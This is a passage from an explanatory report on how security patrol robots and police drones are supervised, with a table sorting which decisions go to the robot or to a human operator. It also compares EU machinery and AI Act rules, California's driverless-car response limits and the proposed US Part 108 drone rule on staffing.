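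In the final shift, the first team tried two commanders at once, one for the west of the town and one for the east. Sensors measured the workload of only one of them. It stayed in the normal range throughout, although the network failed repeatedly and the team had 140 real vehicles in the launch area. Dividing a site by area may therefore make supervision easier, but with the longer queues that occur when operators don't share their robots. A single shift is weak evidence for either effect.

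Newer experiments haven't settled how far these numbers carry over. The FleetScape study used at most 15 drones, and researchers are still studying how swarm size affects the operator, for instance in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026).

### Which decisions to leave to the robot

The depot can sort its decisions by whether anyone can undo them in time, how quickly someone has to make them, and how badly they could hurt somebody.

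| Decision | Can anyone undo it in time? | Time available | Possible harm to people | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive round a parked lorry | Yes | Minutes | Very little at walking pace | Robot |
| Film the person and turn on a light | Mostly | Seconds | Little, apart from privacy | Robot |
| Send a second robot to the fence | Yes | 30 seconds | Very little | Control-room software, and the operator can overrule it |
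| Warn the person through the loudspeaker | Mostly, with an apology | 30 seconds | Annoyance, or a violent reaction | Operator, then the robot if nobody answers |
| Call the guard | Yes, until he arrives | 90 seconds | Little | Operator, then the robot if nobody answers |
| Call an ambulance for someone lying still | Yes | One minute | Serious if nobody calls | Robot, under a standing instruction |
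| Ignore a person for the rest of the night | Not after a theft | Minutes | Little | Operator |
| Call the police | Not once officers confront someone | Minutes | Serious | Operator |
| Lock a gate with people inside | Not in a fire | Seconds | Serious | Operator, who must be able to see the gate |
| Use force | No | Seconds | Severe | A responder at the scene |

Possible harm should be considered first and time pressure last, since otherwise the most urgent and dangerous decisions would all go to the robot. If a decision can hurt someone badly and nobody can reverse it in time, a person should make it, and if no person is available, the robot should not make it either. When the possible harm is small, the robot can decide instead of the operator if time is short, as it does with the loudspeaker warning and the call to the guard.

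The ambulance call is an exception, because the depot's manager has already approved it for a situation that the robot can recognise by measuring whether someone has moved in the past minute. Approving the police call in advance would be much riskier, because the robot cannot determine whether the man by the fence is a criminal.

One objection to the table is that the same decision can belong in different rows on different nights. Driving round a lorry is harmless unless an ambulance needs the lane. The depot can handle some of these cases with conditions, such as "never stop in the fire lane", but a long list of exceptions is hard to test and guards won't remember it. If a row needs more than two or three exceptions, the operator should probably keep the decision.

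Other owners would fill in the table differently. A police force could let a drone launch itself towards an officer who needs backup, as Miami Beach is testing, because staff can recall it. An officer should decide whether the drone follows someone home with its camera, because that intrusion can't be undone, even though it involves no physical force. In defence, some decisions go to senior officials, as under Directive 3000.09.

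### European rules for machines and for AI

Some of these choices are no longer entirely up to the owner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can keep people safe in their working area without permanent interaction with an operator. The depot's patrol robot fits this definition.

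The regulation excludes weapons, aircraft and machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", so it doesn't cover police drones or purpose-built military sentries. It would probably still cover a commercial patrol robot that a police force rents, because the robot wasn't designed specially for the police.

Where relevant, an autonomous machine needs a "supervisory function", which lets a person watch it from a distance and give it a few orders. The main requirements are these:

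- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position.
- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.
- The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly.
- The machine cannot operate if the supervisory function is not active.

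The machine's own control system must also perform the safety functions, even while it carries out a supervisor's order, so an operator cannot make the robot drive over someone's foot by sending it the wrong way. This requirement rules out a purely central design for anything that affects the safety of people nearby, and the supervisory function rules out a purely local one. The European Union has in effect made the mixed design compulsory wherever the supervisory function is relevant.

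The last requirement in the list could cause trouble for a guard robot. If a lost link means that the supervisory function is inactive, the robot has to stop whenever someone jams the link, and it may not continue along the fence or drive back to where it last had a signal. The regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance", which suggests that a gap is acceptable, but it sets no maximum length for one. The regulation is meant to protect people from the machine, and stopping the robot does that even if it leaves the depot's goods unprotected.

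An operator who steers the robot remotely counts as a driver, and stricter rules then apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This works much like a heartbeat with a timeout, and the regulation doesn't set the timeout's length. It also doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, although it may be hard to give anyone a complete and accurate view of forty robots at once.

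The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, deals with harm from a system's judgements as well as its movements. Makers of systems it classes as high-risk must enable people to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Many systems that recognise faces from a distance are classed as high-risk. A patrol robot that detects only that a person is present probably isn't, unless it also has a high-risk function.

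For face recognition at a distance, the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border forces if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A private site with a single operator at night therefore could not act on a match until a second qualified person had checked it. This is the closest European law comes to setting a minimum number of operators, but the rule applies to each match, regardless of how many robots the site uses.

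The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but not ordinary police systems. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### American rules for driverless cars and drones

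California has gone furthest in regulating how quickly companies must answer, but only for driverless cars. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

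The rules also set training and licensing standards for the staff who drive or advise the cars remotely. The announcement includes no minimum number of remote staff, but the California DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. It could therefore respond to a shortage of remote staff by reducing the number of cars.

A time limit can also act as a staffing rule. In the control room with 40 robots, the same formula as before gives about 27% of requests waiting more than 30 seconds with three operators, about 6% with four and about 1% with five. Under a time limit, a company with better software can employ fewer operators, whereas a fixed ratio would force a company with good robots to employ as many as one with bad robots. But a company can meet the limit on every ordinary day and still miss it in a blackout, so the regulator would need to check the figures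 for the worst hour of the year.

The announcement does not extend these duties to patrol or delivery robots. An electronic closure would have been useful in Chandler, Arizona, where police had to phone DoorDash about a delivery robot in the middle of a SWAT operation. A city could write a similar duty into its permits for robots on pavements and in public car parks.

American police still depend on waivers to fly drones beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. The rule would cover uses including "civic interest", according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), and the business aviation association NBAA (2025) lists public safety flights among them. The FAA sent a draft of the final rule for government review in July 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December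 Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the review was still under way.

The proposal shifts responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation that runs the flights. Each company would have to name an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and adequate staff training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). A second role, the flight coordinator, would be required only if the drone maker's instructions call for one, according to a guide by the drone company SkyTrade. If the final rule keeps this provision, the maker's manual will determine much of the staffing. The maker knows the drone best, but it also has an incentive to require fewer staff because that helps it sell more drones.

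| Rules | Wheeled robot at a private depot | Police drone | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery regulation | Covered in the EU | Excluded | A supervisory function, but no number of supervisors |
| EU AI Act | Covered in the EU if it has a high-risk function | Covered in the EU if it has a high-risk function | Trained people, and usually two to confirm a face match |
| California's driverless-car rules | Apparently not covered | Not covered | Training standards and a 30-second limit for emergency calls |
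| Proposed US Part 108 | Not covered | Covered in the US | A named supervisor, and a flight coordinator if the maker requires one |

A wheeled security robot on private land in the United States appears to fall outside all four. Even where they apply, none appears to require a minimum number of operators for a fleet of security robots, an available responder, or a test in which every robot asks for help at once. A depot can write these requirements into its contract with the security firm. It could require the firm to answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds, measured separately for each hour of the night. Once a year, it could also cut power to the Wi-Fi to check who responds in person.
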